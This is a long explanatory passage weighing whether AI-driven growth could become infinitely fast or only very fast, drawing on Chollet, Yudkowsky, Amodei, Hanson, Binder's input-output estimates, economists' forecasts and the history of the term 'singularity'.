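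### Chollet on "exponential friction"

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued more broadly in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that speeding up one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. He compared improving an AI's "brain" while leaving its body and surroundings alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output.

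In a 2019 interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explained further that "exponential progress triggers exponential friction". For example, a device that measured its own acceleration and used its engine to accelerate even harder would in theory go faster and faster, but air resistance would limit its top speed. Without air, it would run into another limit, and ultimately the speed of light.

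Chollet's main evidence is science, which improves its own tools through computers and the internet. The number of researchers and the resources they use have grown exponentially, but in his view progress has stayed linear. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of past discoveries and found no clear rise over the last century or so. Chollet thinks progress has not sped up because researchers must spend more effort keeping in touch with one another, learn more before they can contribute, and run more expensive experiments once the easy ones are done. Only the last obstacle is physical. The others are institutional or come from the limits of human brains, although his example of the accelerating device suggests a physical limit. He calls the conclusion an intuition and says it proves nothing.

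Even if Chollet is right about science, his pattern does not impose a speed limit. Suppose each doubling of research resources yields the same amount of progress. If resources double every 15 years, progress is linear and slow. If AI makes them double every year, progress is still linear but 15 times as fast, and if the doubling time keeps shrinking, progress accelerates. Progress would stay at its old pace only if something stopped resources from growing faster.

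Yudkowsky answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that intelligent agents often get past bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of running out of wheat in the year 1200. He accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear but blames human bureaucracy, which a single AI would not have. His best argument is that showing learning requires *some* experience does not show that it requires a lot, or that gathering it takes thirty years rather than three days. He also guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast, but could do no new physics or biology experiments, might make progress 50 times as fast. That would be a large acceleration, but 95% of the possible gain would be lost to other steps.

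Yudkowsky agrees that growth has limits, because no mind can expand faster than light and growth must stop when usable matter and energy run out. But he warns against treating anything finite as harmless, since a supernova is not infinitely hot either. He and Chollet therefore agree that progress cannot reach infinite speed, but they differ over how far away the limits are.

More recent sceptics doubt the strength of the feedback loop rather than the speed of its slowest step. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Nathan Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), accepts that self-improvement is real but does not expect it to lead to a sudden takeoff. If they are right, progress would fall well short of infinite speed even if every factory and laboratory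 worked instantly. The physical delays would remain even if the loop proved stronger than they think.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei lists physical, biological and institutional delays among the limits on a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Two other limits he lists, missing data and unpredictable systems, can make intelligence useless even when there is no delay. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster predict only slightly further ahead.

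Amodei borrows from economics the idea that an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He suggests asking, for each task, how much extra intelligence would help and what else would then be in short supply. Applying this to biology, he estimates that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, a tenfold acceleration.

The estimate rests on how biologists have made major discoveries. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and the same few people often make several of them. Many could have been made much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that in such cases scientists lacked insight, and that many discoveries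 do not depend on one another. But he is guessing from a handful of successes, which leaves out the ideas that seemed equally clever and failed in the laboratory.

Amodei does not rule out 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical about 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten also averages 100 per year, because he expects an "unavoidable constant delay" at the start rather than a cap on the average rate. Suppose a cure takes four rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the one before. No cure could arrive in less than two years, but a thousand projects running in parallel could each produce one at the two-year mark.

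### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most of the delay comes after invention. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists the steps in their account: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor see speed limits at every step.

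Their examples are mainly institutional. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Prospect reports that they have studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often fail in practice. It also reports that self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. In their September 2025 follow-up guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason step by step, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Even when hundreds of millions of people can get access to a new model overnight, they may still take years to change how they work.

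They also think that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design does not remove bottlenecks outside the AI. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan made the same exception in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a conference talk, where he defended the framework "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He still expects the big effects to take decades, as he said on the podcast that Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* is based on.

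Slow hospitals and cautious employers delay the benefits of AI, but a company that uses its own models to build better models is an exception because it does not have to wait for them. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold the company back only by affecting what it needs from outside, such as chips, electricity, permits and revenue. In a 2026 post, Narayanan also describes a delay inside companies. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, because people still do the work that connects the precisely specified tasks. He welcomes this human bottleneck as a way to keep control. The delay is therefore partly a choice, and companies in a race might choose differently.

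### Four ways around a slow step

People who expect delays to matter less usually suggest running slow steps in parallel, simulating them, doing fewer of them, or replacing them with something faster.

Parallel work shortens a project when the tasks do not depend on one another's results, and sometimes even when they seem to. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 1,024 narrow temperature bands contains the point at which an alloy cracks, and each test takes a week. Testing one sample at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten weeks. Testing 31 samples at a time takes two weeks, because each round narrows the range to one thirty-second. Testing 1,023 samples at once takes one week. This saves nine weeks, but it uses about a hundred times as many samples and requires someone to build the extra equipment. No number of samples can produce the answer in less than the week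 that a single test takes.

Simulation can go below that minimum if the model is accurate enough for people to act on its results without checking each one. Models of protein structure have come close to this accuracy. Nobody yet has the measurements needed to build a comparable model of ageing, and long-range forecasts of chaotic systems may never be accurate enough.

Running fewer trials helps if researchers learn more from each one, through better design or better use of old data. Amodei expects AI to do this too. But going from ten rounds of experiments to one makes a project at most ten times as fast, and only going to zero would remove the delay. Researchers can skip experiments entirely when existing knowledge already contains the answer, but not when they need facts about the world that nobody has measured.

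Redesigning the slow step could shorten delays the most. Engineers can make parts smaller, so that they move and cool faster, or replace a slow reaction with a quick one. The formula for the steel bar gives a time of about a trillionth of a second for a part one atom across. This is only a rough guide to how far delays could shrink, because the strength of bulk steel means little at that scale. Yudkowsky's series of halving times, which starts with a two-year step, would need some 66 halvings to reach a step that short. A real factory would hit other limits much sooner, since it has to place enormous numbers of atoms, many of them in sequence.

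Any mixture of these methods might be enough for a very fast intelligence explosion, but infinite speed would require either an endless series of redesigns or a way for AI to improve itself without new experiments or machines.

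## The argument for growth that is very fast but finite

People who expect very fast but finite growth accept that factories take time to build, and they estimate how quickly an economy that runs itself could double in size. Most of their estimates range from a few months to a few years. The world economy now takes about 20 years to double.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked at the same accelerating history that others had fitted with a hyperbola and found that a few exponential curves fit it better. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used estimates of world output going back two million years. The best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. A blend of three exponentials missed by 1.7%, although it also had more numbers to adjust. On this reading, growth was steady for very long periods and twice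 switched to a much faster rate:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 | 144 times |

Another speed-up of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between one and three weeks. Hanson (2000) offered this only as an extrapolation, writing in the December 2000 version of the paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century. Two switches are very little evidence for a third. Growth in the industrial mode has also lagged behind the fitted curves, which imply that the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5% a year around 2020, when the real figure was closer to 3%.

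In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson repeated the forecast with a current doubling time of 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and concluded that the economy would soon double every week to month. Those inputs give a doubling time of three weeks to three months.

If new growth modes kept arriving, each a hundred times faster than the last and lasting a similar number of doublings, the total time would be finite, as in Yudkowsky's series of halving times. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes, and he expected growth to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next switch.

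### What a technology would have to do

The growth modes don't show what could cause another switch. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that a technology would have to make almost every kind of investment more productive for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power, which was doubling every two years.

The reason is the bottleneck problem that Chollet later described. For example, even free electricity generation would have only a small effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery.

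His model puts a number on the requirement. It has three equations:

- r = p + g. Investors demand a return r that covers their impatience p, about 3% a year, plus the growth rate g of consumption per person, about 2%.
- r = i·A. Capital yields a total return A, and investors keep a share i of it. The rest goes to others, for instance to competitors who copy an idea. Hanson set i at one half.
- g + n = s·A. Total growth, including population growth n of 1.4%, equals the return times the share s of capital that goes into making more capital.

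Combining them gives A = (p − n)/(i − s). With s at 34%, Hanson's estimate for 1995, A is 1.6%/0.16, or 10% a year. An economy that doubles every two years grows about 35% a year, and solving the equations for that rate gives s = 48% and A = 73%. Since A is the return on the *worst* project that investors still fund, even that project would have to earn about seven times as much as in 1995.

The required return becomes infinite when s reaches 50%, but the model does not predict infinite growth. At that point investors' impatience no longer limits growth, and the economy grows as fast as its technology allows. Hanson doubted that any single invention could bring this about quickly, but he thought all new technologies together might do so in about 150 years.

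Machines that replace human workers are the most plausible exception, because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds such machines to a standard growth model. Before they arrive, human labour has a weight of 0.25 in production, computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. General technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a rate of 34.7%. Growth is then

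(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

Once computers can do every job, the weight of human labour moves to them:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

The economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If people kept a fifth of labour's weight, because customers want some services from a human, the economy would double every 27 months.

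These figures leave out physical delays, since Hanson assumes that new machines are ready for use as soon as someone pays for them. They also depend on steady technological progress. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, replacing only 4% of human labour's weight is enough to make growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. Finding a finite rate that does not depend on such assumptions requires looking at how long machines take to make more machines.

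### Why industry would accelerate after software

Davidson and Hadshar address that question in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect physical production to speed up later than AI research because office tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. The tasks needed for AI research are less varied than physical work, leave plenty of written records to learn from, and take place entirely on computers.

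They also expect industry to speed up more slowly, partly because factories take longer to build than AI models take to train. In addition, AI software now doubles in efficiency every year or less, while they guess that robots take one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a new AI immediately but would have to wait years for the first few million robots.

In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and AI would tell each of them how to do the job better while coordinating whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that former office workers would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these factors and rounding gives about ten times today's physical output.

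The tenfold figure looks high. The threefold gain for firms comes from comparing the best firms with the average, and good management is only one reason some firms do better. Damon Binder, whose calculation follows, uses US data in which a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. He credits AI with closing only about a third of that gap. Ten times the output would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, however well AI directs the workers.

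In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number could double in about a year with today's physical technology.

One estimate starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in roughly two years. Running the factories day and night under better management could cut the doubling time to a year or less.

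The other method, which Davidson and Hadshar trust less, starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked around the clock and twice as well as an average labourer, it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories to be built within weeks, which would be extremely expensive or impossible. Allowing for this lengthens the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it again to about one.

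The doubling time would start at a year and then shrink. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become twice as easy to make after every one to five doublings in their number. If it took three, the robot population would double three times at one year each, three times at six months each, three times at three months each and so on, and would become infinite after six years. They do not accept that conclusion, and instead expect a third stage, based on nanotechnology, in which doubling times level off at days or weeks.

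### How fast factories could build factories

Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and is a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses detailed industrial data instead of such rough estimates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he calculates how fast US industry could copy itself if AI and robots did all the work and no other technology improved.

His data come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts in AI Frontiers that Leontief used it in 1945 to project US steel needs in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government bases its tables on a survey of businesses conducted every five years. The latest detailed tables describe about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the machines and buildings that each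 industry owns.

An economy with two industries can show how such data yield a growth rate. Suppose it has 100 identical machines and needs no human labour. A machine in the steelworks makes 2 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in the workshop uses 2 tonnes of steel a year to build one new machine. One machine in ten wears out each year.

With 50 machines in the steelworks and 50 in the workshop, the economy makes 100 tonnes of steel a year and turns it into 50 new machines. Ten of these replace worn-out ones, so the economy grows at 40% a year and doubles every 1.7 years. Any other split is slower. If 80 machines make steel, the other 20 can build only 20 new machines, and most of the steel goes unused. If 80 machines are in the workshop, they have enough steel for only 20 new machines. In both cases the economy grows at 10% a year.

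The highest rate that any split can sustain, here 40%, is called the von Neumann growth rate. This rate stays the same as long as production methods do, so growth is exponential and finite at every date. Speeding up one industry can raise the rate only so far. If the workshop took no time, all 100 machines could make steel, and growth would reach only 90%.

Binder does the same with 398 industries. Each product's yearly output has to cover what other industries use up, what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and g times the stock of that product they must own, where g is the growth rate. In the toy economy, the workshop makes 50 machines a year. None are used up as materials, 10 replace worn-out machines, and the other 40 add to the stock of 100, which again gives g = 40%. For the real tables, a computer finds the largest g that works for all products at once.

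The next table gives his results as doubling times in years. Each row adds a cost to the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as today | Plants run day and night, with realistic stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| + robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| + costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| + construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
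| + consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns.

### Robots, chips and construction delays

Robots would add little to the doubling time because they would be cheap compared with the value of their work. Binder assumes a price of $30,000. A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock would do about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. The whole economy would take much longer to double because the robots also need steel mills, power stations and buildings to work with.

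The computing estimate is more uncertain. Binder assumes that one server can do the work of more than a hundred people, but this relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. He writes in AI Frontiers that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in the figures he published in May, the same increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years if plants run as they do today.

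Chip-making could also be a bottleneck for reasons other than cost. In the fastest-growing economy, data centres account for only 0.5% of output and robots for 1.4%, so Binder sees room to spend much more on chips. But even a product that makes up a tiny part of the economy can stop everything else if nobody can make more of it in time. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that are extremely hard to build, and more money may not produce them much sooner. Binder admits that he has not studied this in detail and that the broad industry categories in his tables could hide the problem. Factories might manage with older chips, which are easier to make in large numbers.

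Construction delays slow growth without stopping it. Binder's central case assumes that materials wait an average of one month before they become useful as equipment and six months before they become useful as buildings. The average wait is only about half the construction time, because builders put in the materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If building materials took a full two years to become useful, the doubling time with plants running day and night would rise from 0.9 to only 1.4 years. A delay can therefore be longer than the economy's doubling time. The same delay slows growth more when the economy is growing faster, because a machine that sits unfinished for a year could otherwise have helped to double output.

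### Ores and oil

Faster growth would force miners to dig poorer ores, but this would slow growth only slightly because mining is such a small part of the economy. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne, and iron about one and a half times as much. Together, these increases would lower a 79% annual growth rate by about two percentage points.

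Copper could set a harder limit on a much larger economy. By the time the economy was ten times today's size, miners would be approaching ores with only about 0.1% copper. Below that level, the metal no longer forms separate grains that miners can sort out of the rock, and the energy needed per tonne may jump a hundredfold or more. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though cables and motors would be somewhat bulkier.

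Oil is the more serious problem. Building enough machinery and infrastructure for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil if production methods did not change. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder calculates that an economy would double every 1.4 years on nuclear power and every 1.5 years on solar power with batteries, instead of every 0.9 years. The solar figure is optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which he agrees is not enough for a reliable supply.

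### A slow start

Today's economy is badly suited to growing this fast because it makes too many consumer goods and too few of the things that go into new factories. In the fastest-growing mix, construction would rise from about 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Machine builders can expand quickly because they start small. Electricity generation expands more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive to build.

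Binder therefore uses electricity to measure the transition. If full automation arrived tomorrow, output would double after about four years and again about two years later. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little, much as in Solomonoff's model. In a simplified version of the calculation, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of the economy's output into automated factories, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The automated part of the economy grows so quickly that it catches up with the rest even from a tiny start.

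### Production methods for cheap labour

Binder gets a yearly doubling by assuming that robots take over today's jobs without changing how the work is done. But companies chose today's methods because human workers are expensive and need offices, canteens and driver's cabs. Leaving out what only people need shortens the doubling time from about a year to nine and a half months. Binder considers this the most certain of the possible reductions.

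Companies could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a machine that lasts thirty years, so the machine would matter little for nearly all of that time. Where labour is cheap, it also makes sense to use more of it and fewer machines. Binder estimates that robots would cost about 8% of today's wages. A steel mill from 1947 with fifty workers might then be a better investment than one from 2017 with five workers but far more machinery per tonne of steel.

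Binder tested this by having a computer choose a method for each of 97 products from US tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. It often chose older methods. By his measure, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's if its labour had been free. Combining all these changes gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

The lower end of that range is much less reliable, because many products of 1947 are hard to compare with modern ones, and a plant using old methods would still have to fit into a modern supply chain. The range also leaves out consumption and the effects of poorer ores and less oil. Binder assumes that AI removes all regulatory delays but that physical ones remain, such as the time concrete takes to harden. He does not think existing methods could go much faster.

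### Demand, human tasks and regulation

Some critics ask who would buy the output of an economy that doubles every year. Binder answers that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a good answer for the first few years, but an economy doubling every year would grow tenfold in about 3.3 years. After that, further growth would have to come from new wants, arms races or companies competing to own more machines.

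Consumption also takes resources away from growth. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces. Binder finds that a fully automated economy would double every 20 months if they consumed half. He expects rival countries to reinvest more than half of their output, because a country that reinvested everything would produce about twice as much after two years as one that started at the same size and reinvested half.

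Tasks that robots cannot do might also limit growth. Binder points out that if one task in twenty still needed people, workers could move there from all the other tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. At one doubling a year, this would take a little over four years. After that, growth would depend on automating the last tasks or finding ways to do without them. Binder expects AI to have solved the problem by then, which is plausible for factory work but cannot be shown from input-output tables.

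Regulation could stop growth long before any of this. Binder doubts that it would, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and countries that refused to build one would fall behind those that did. A permanent worldwide ban would probably be hard to maintain, as he argues, but rules could delay the start by many years. The countries with the best chip factories and machine builders would have much more influence over the timing than the rest. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, defining explosive growth as roughly ten times the usual rate.

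A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, made a more general criticism: the calculation shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables describe what factories could produce, not whether their owners would build them.

### Why most economists expect slower growth

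Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, compared with official long-run projections of about 1.7%.

Some low estimates assume much weaker AI, so they don't apply to a world where machines do all the work. Daron Acemoglu, whose work Karger and colleagues summarise, expects AI to raise productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year, because he considers most of the tasks it can affect either low in value or hard to automate reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points, based on the tasks that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could help with.

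Binder argues that any forecast of slow growth is therefore a forecast that full automation will not happen, but the survey suggests that this is only part of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, this scenario includes robots that can do every task in an autonomous factory. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average. Even if it came true, their median forecast for 2050 was growth of 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in about 20 years. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that AI experts forecast 5.3%. Both forecasts are far below Binder's figures.

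Part of the gap arises because the economists forecast GDP, which depends on prices, while Binder counts physical output and expects goods to become extremely cheap. But the main difference is in their assumptions about adoption. Survey respondents read a description of what AI *could* do and were told that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties might delay its use. Binder assumes that robots have already replaced people throughout the supply chain, from mining to machining, and that their owners reinvest much of what they make.

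Their disagreement is therefore about whether capable machines would take over the whole process of making more machines. The economists cite the slow spread of earlier technologies, which is good evidence that this transition could take decades but weaker evidence about growth afterwards. Electricity and computers made each worker more productive, but every new factory still needed workers, which factories could not produce.

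## The singularity as a metaphor for radical change

An economy that doubled every year would always remain finite, but many people would still call its arrival a singularity, meaning a radical break rather than infinite speed. Physical delays cannot rule out a singularity in this looser sense, which is also the older one.

### From an obituary to science fiction

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word "singularity" in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of his friend, a pioneer of computing. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster. These changes seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam did not mention machine intelligence or a quantity that becomes infinite. He also did not say which of them chose the word,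 though later writers credit von Neumann.

In mathematics, a function approaches no single value, finite or infinite, at an essential singularity. For example, e^(1/x) goes to infinity as x falls to zero from above, but goes to zero as x rises to zero from below. This behavior would suit a claim about unpredictability better than one about infinite speed, but Ulam may only have meant that the change would be fundamental.

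In his own writing, von Neumann worried more about running out of space than about speed. In *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), he argued that faster technology had done little to shorten how long things took, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most processes. People had instead used the extra speed to do things on a larger scale in the same time. By 1955 that scale was approaching the size of the Earth, and he expected the resulting crisis to grow far worse by 1980. On this account, the most important delays were human, so machines that replaced people at every step would leave only the physical delays.

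Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. SF Dictionary's *Singularity* traces this meaning to a 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, in which Vinge predicted machines more intelligent than people. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, because both were impenetrable. The problem had already affected his own work, as he thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war in the intervening years to hold progress back.

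Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try out ideas in their heads. He expected machines that ran such simulations much faster still to bring a comparable change. He wrote of an "exponential runaway" that might happen "in the blink of an eye", but he did not say that anything would become infinite. He also thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress, whereas Vinge himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essential cause.

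Vinge used "singularity" to mean both a radical break and a point beyond which people could not predict. Felten, on Princeton CITP, says Vinge adopted the word from mathematics, where it describes growth rates that go to infinity. But in 1983 Vinge compared the singularity to a black hole, and his point was that nobody can see inside one.

In an email debate, Vinge, in *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. This position is much weaker than calling the future "unknowable", and Hanson, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), found it hard to object to. Hal Finney, in *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), added that even ants can predict some of what humans do.

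### Kurzweil's finite singularity

Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He writes that growth will look almost vertical, but that the rates will mathematically "still be finite". He expects the apparent break in history to exist only for people who have not enhanced their brains with technology.

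In the book's epilogue, Kurzweil (2005) asks, "How singular is the Singularity?" and answers that neither computation nor memory nor anything else measurable will become infinite. He estimates that the universe can support about 10^90 calculations per second, or perhaps 10^120 on more speculative theories. He expects civilisation to reach 10^60 by 2099, a hundred doublings below the lower of these limits.

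He allows one exception, in which future minds create and colonise other universes. Their intelligence could then eventually exceed any finite level, which he says is exactly what happens at a mathematical singularity. The comparison is mistaken, because at a mathematical singularity the quantity exceeds every finite level *before a fixed date*. Exponential growth also exceeds any finite level eventually, as does adding one unit a year. New universes would remove a limit on size, but they would not make growth infinitely fast.

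Kurzweil assumes that the pace of progress doubles every decade, which would make progress ever faster but never infinite. Some of his forecasts still sound like Yudkowsky's series of halving times. Measuring progress at the pace of the year 2000, he expected the first twenty years' worth after 2000 to take fourteen years and the next twenty years' worth to take seven. If the waits kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. If the pace instead doubles smoothly every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These waits shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, a series whose sum has no upper limit.

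In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says he uses the term "as a metaphor" for a shift too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. He still expects it around 2045.

None of the three writers most responsible for the word "singularity" predicted an infinite quantity. The idea that a quantity would become infinite comes from Solomonoff's equations, which he did not take literally, and from Yudkowsky's early essay. Hutter later defined the singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time, though he thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent it.

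### What physicists do with an infinity

When a physical theory predicts an infinite quantity, physicists usually conclude that the theory is incomplete. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of an early model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. Calculations showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second. Since the model treated the electrons and the nucleus as points, the distance between them would shrink to zero and their attraction would become infinite. Physicists replaced the model with quantum theory rather than conclude that atoms contained real infinities.

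Similarly, black holes have infinitely dense centres in general relativity, the current theory of gravity. According to Hut, physicists use "singularity" here to mean an unknown core that they expect a better theory to describe without infinities.

Hut thinks that predictions of a technological singularity are wrong for the same reason. But his example is exponential growth in computing, which never reaches infinity. His argument does apply to Solomonoff's equations and to hyperbolas fitted to historical data. An exponential trend can also fail, but there is no predicted infinity to show in advance that it will.

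A theory can be useful even if it produces infinities. In Soft Machines' *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, the physicist Richard Jones describes Sam Edwards's theory of polymers, which are long chain molecules. The theory treats the chains as wiggly at every scale. This produces infinities because it ignores the fact that real chains are made of atoms and are not wiggly below that size. At larger scales, the theory works very well.

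A hyperbolic growth curve might fail in either way. It could be like Edwards's theory, accurate as long as the doubling time is much longer than the time needed to build a factory or raise a child. Or it could be like the planetary atom and omit something important from the start. The infinity shows only that the curve must fail by a certain date, not how it will fail. World population stopped following its curve decades before that date, for reasons unrelated to a minimum delay. Edwards also had an advantage over people who model growth, because he knew how large atoms were. Nobody has a reliable figure for the shortest possible delay in making better machines.

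Jones doubts that technology is on a hyperbolic path. To produce a singularity, engineers would have to keep raising the percentage by which they improve their devices each year. Better tools might let them do so, but the remaining problems also get harder, and he sees no clear evidence that better tools outweigh the added difficulty. He notes that the industrial revolution raised the rate of progress, but that the rate then settled at a higher level instead of rising forever.

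He also objects that technology is many different things, so no single number can measure its progress. The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) similarly notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth in intelligence on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale would not remove a true hyperbolic infinity, however, because the logarithm of 1/(1 − t) rises more slowly than 1/(1 − t) but still becomes infinite at t = 1.

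Felten goes further than Jones and says he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. Christiano replied on Princeton CITP that almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run, as the simplest economic models of self-sustaining growth predict. Kremer's model of population and ideas and Solomonoff's equations are both theories of this kind, so a theoretical basis does exist. But it only weakly supports a real infinity, because neither model includes the time it takes to raise a researcher or build a computer.

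Christiano expects growth rates to stop rising eventually, with progress slowing even before it reaches the limits of technology and resources. He thinks the important question is whether the economy could first grow by 10% a year, doubling in about seven years, or by 100%, doubling every year. Both rates are finite, but he thinks most people would count a large enough increase in growth as a singularity.

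### Why an exponential curve has no special moment

If a quantity doubles every year, a chart of its past thirty years, scaled to fit the page, looks almost flat until it shoots up at the right-hand edge. The last year accounts for half the height of the curve, and the last three years for seven eighths. A thirty-year chart drawn ten years earlier or later and scaled the same way would look the same.

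Kevin Kelly concludes in the Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the apparent take-off is an illusion that moves with the observer. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a chart showing the same take-off in 1800 and decided that the singularity was happening then. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years after writing it and still holds this view.

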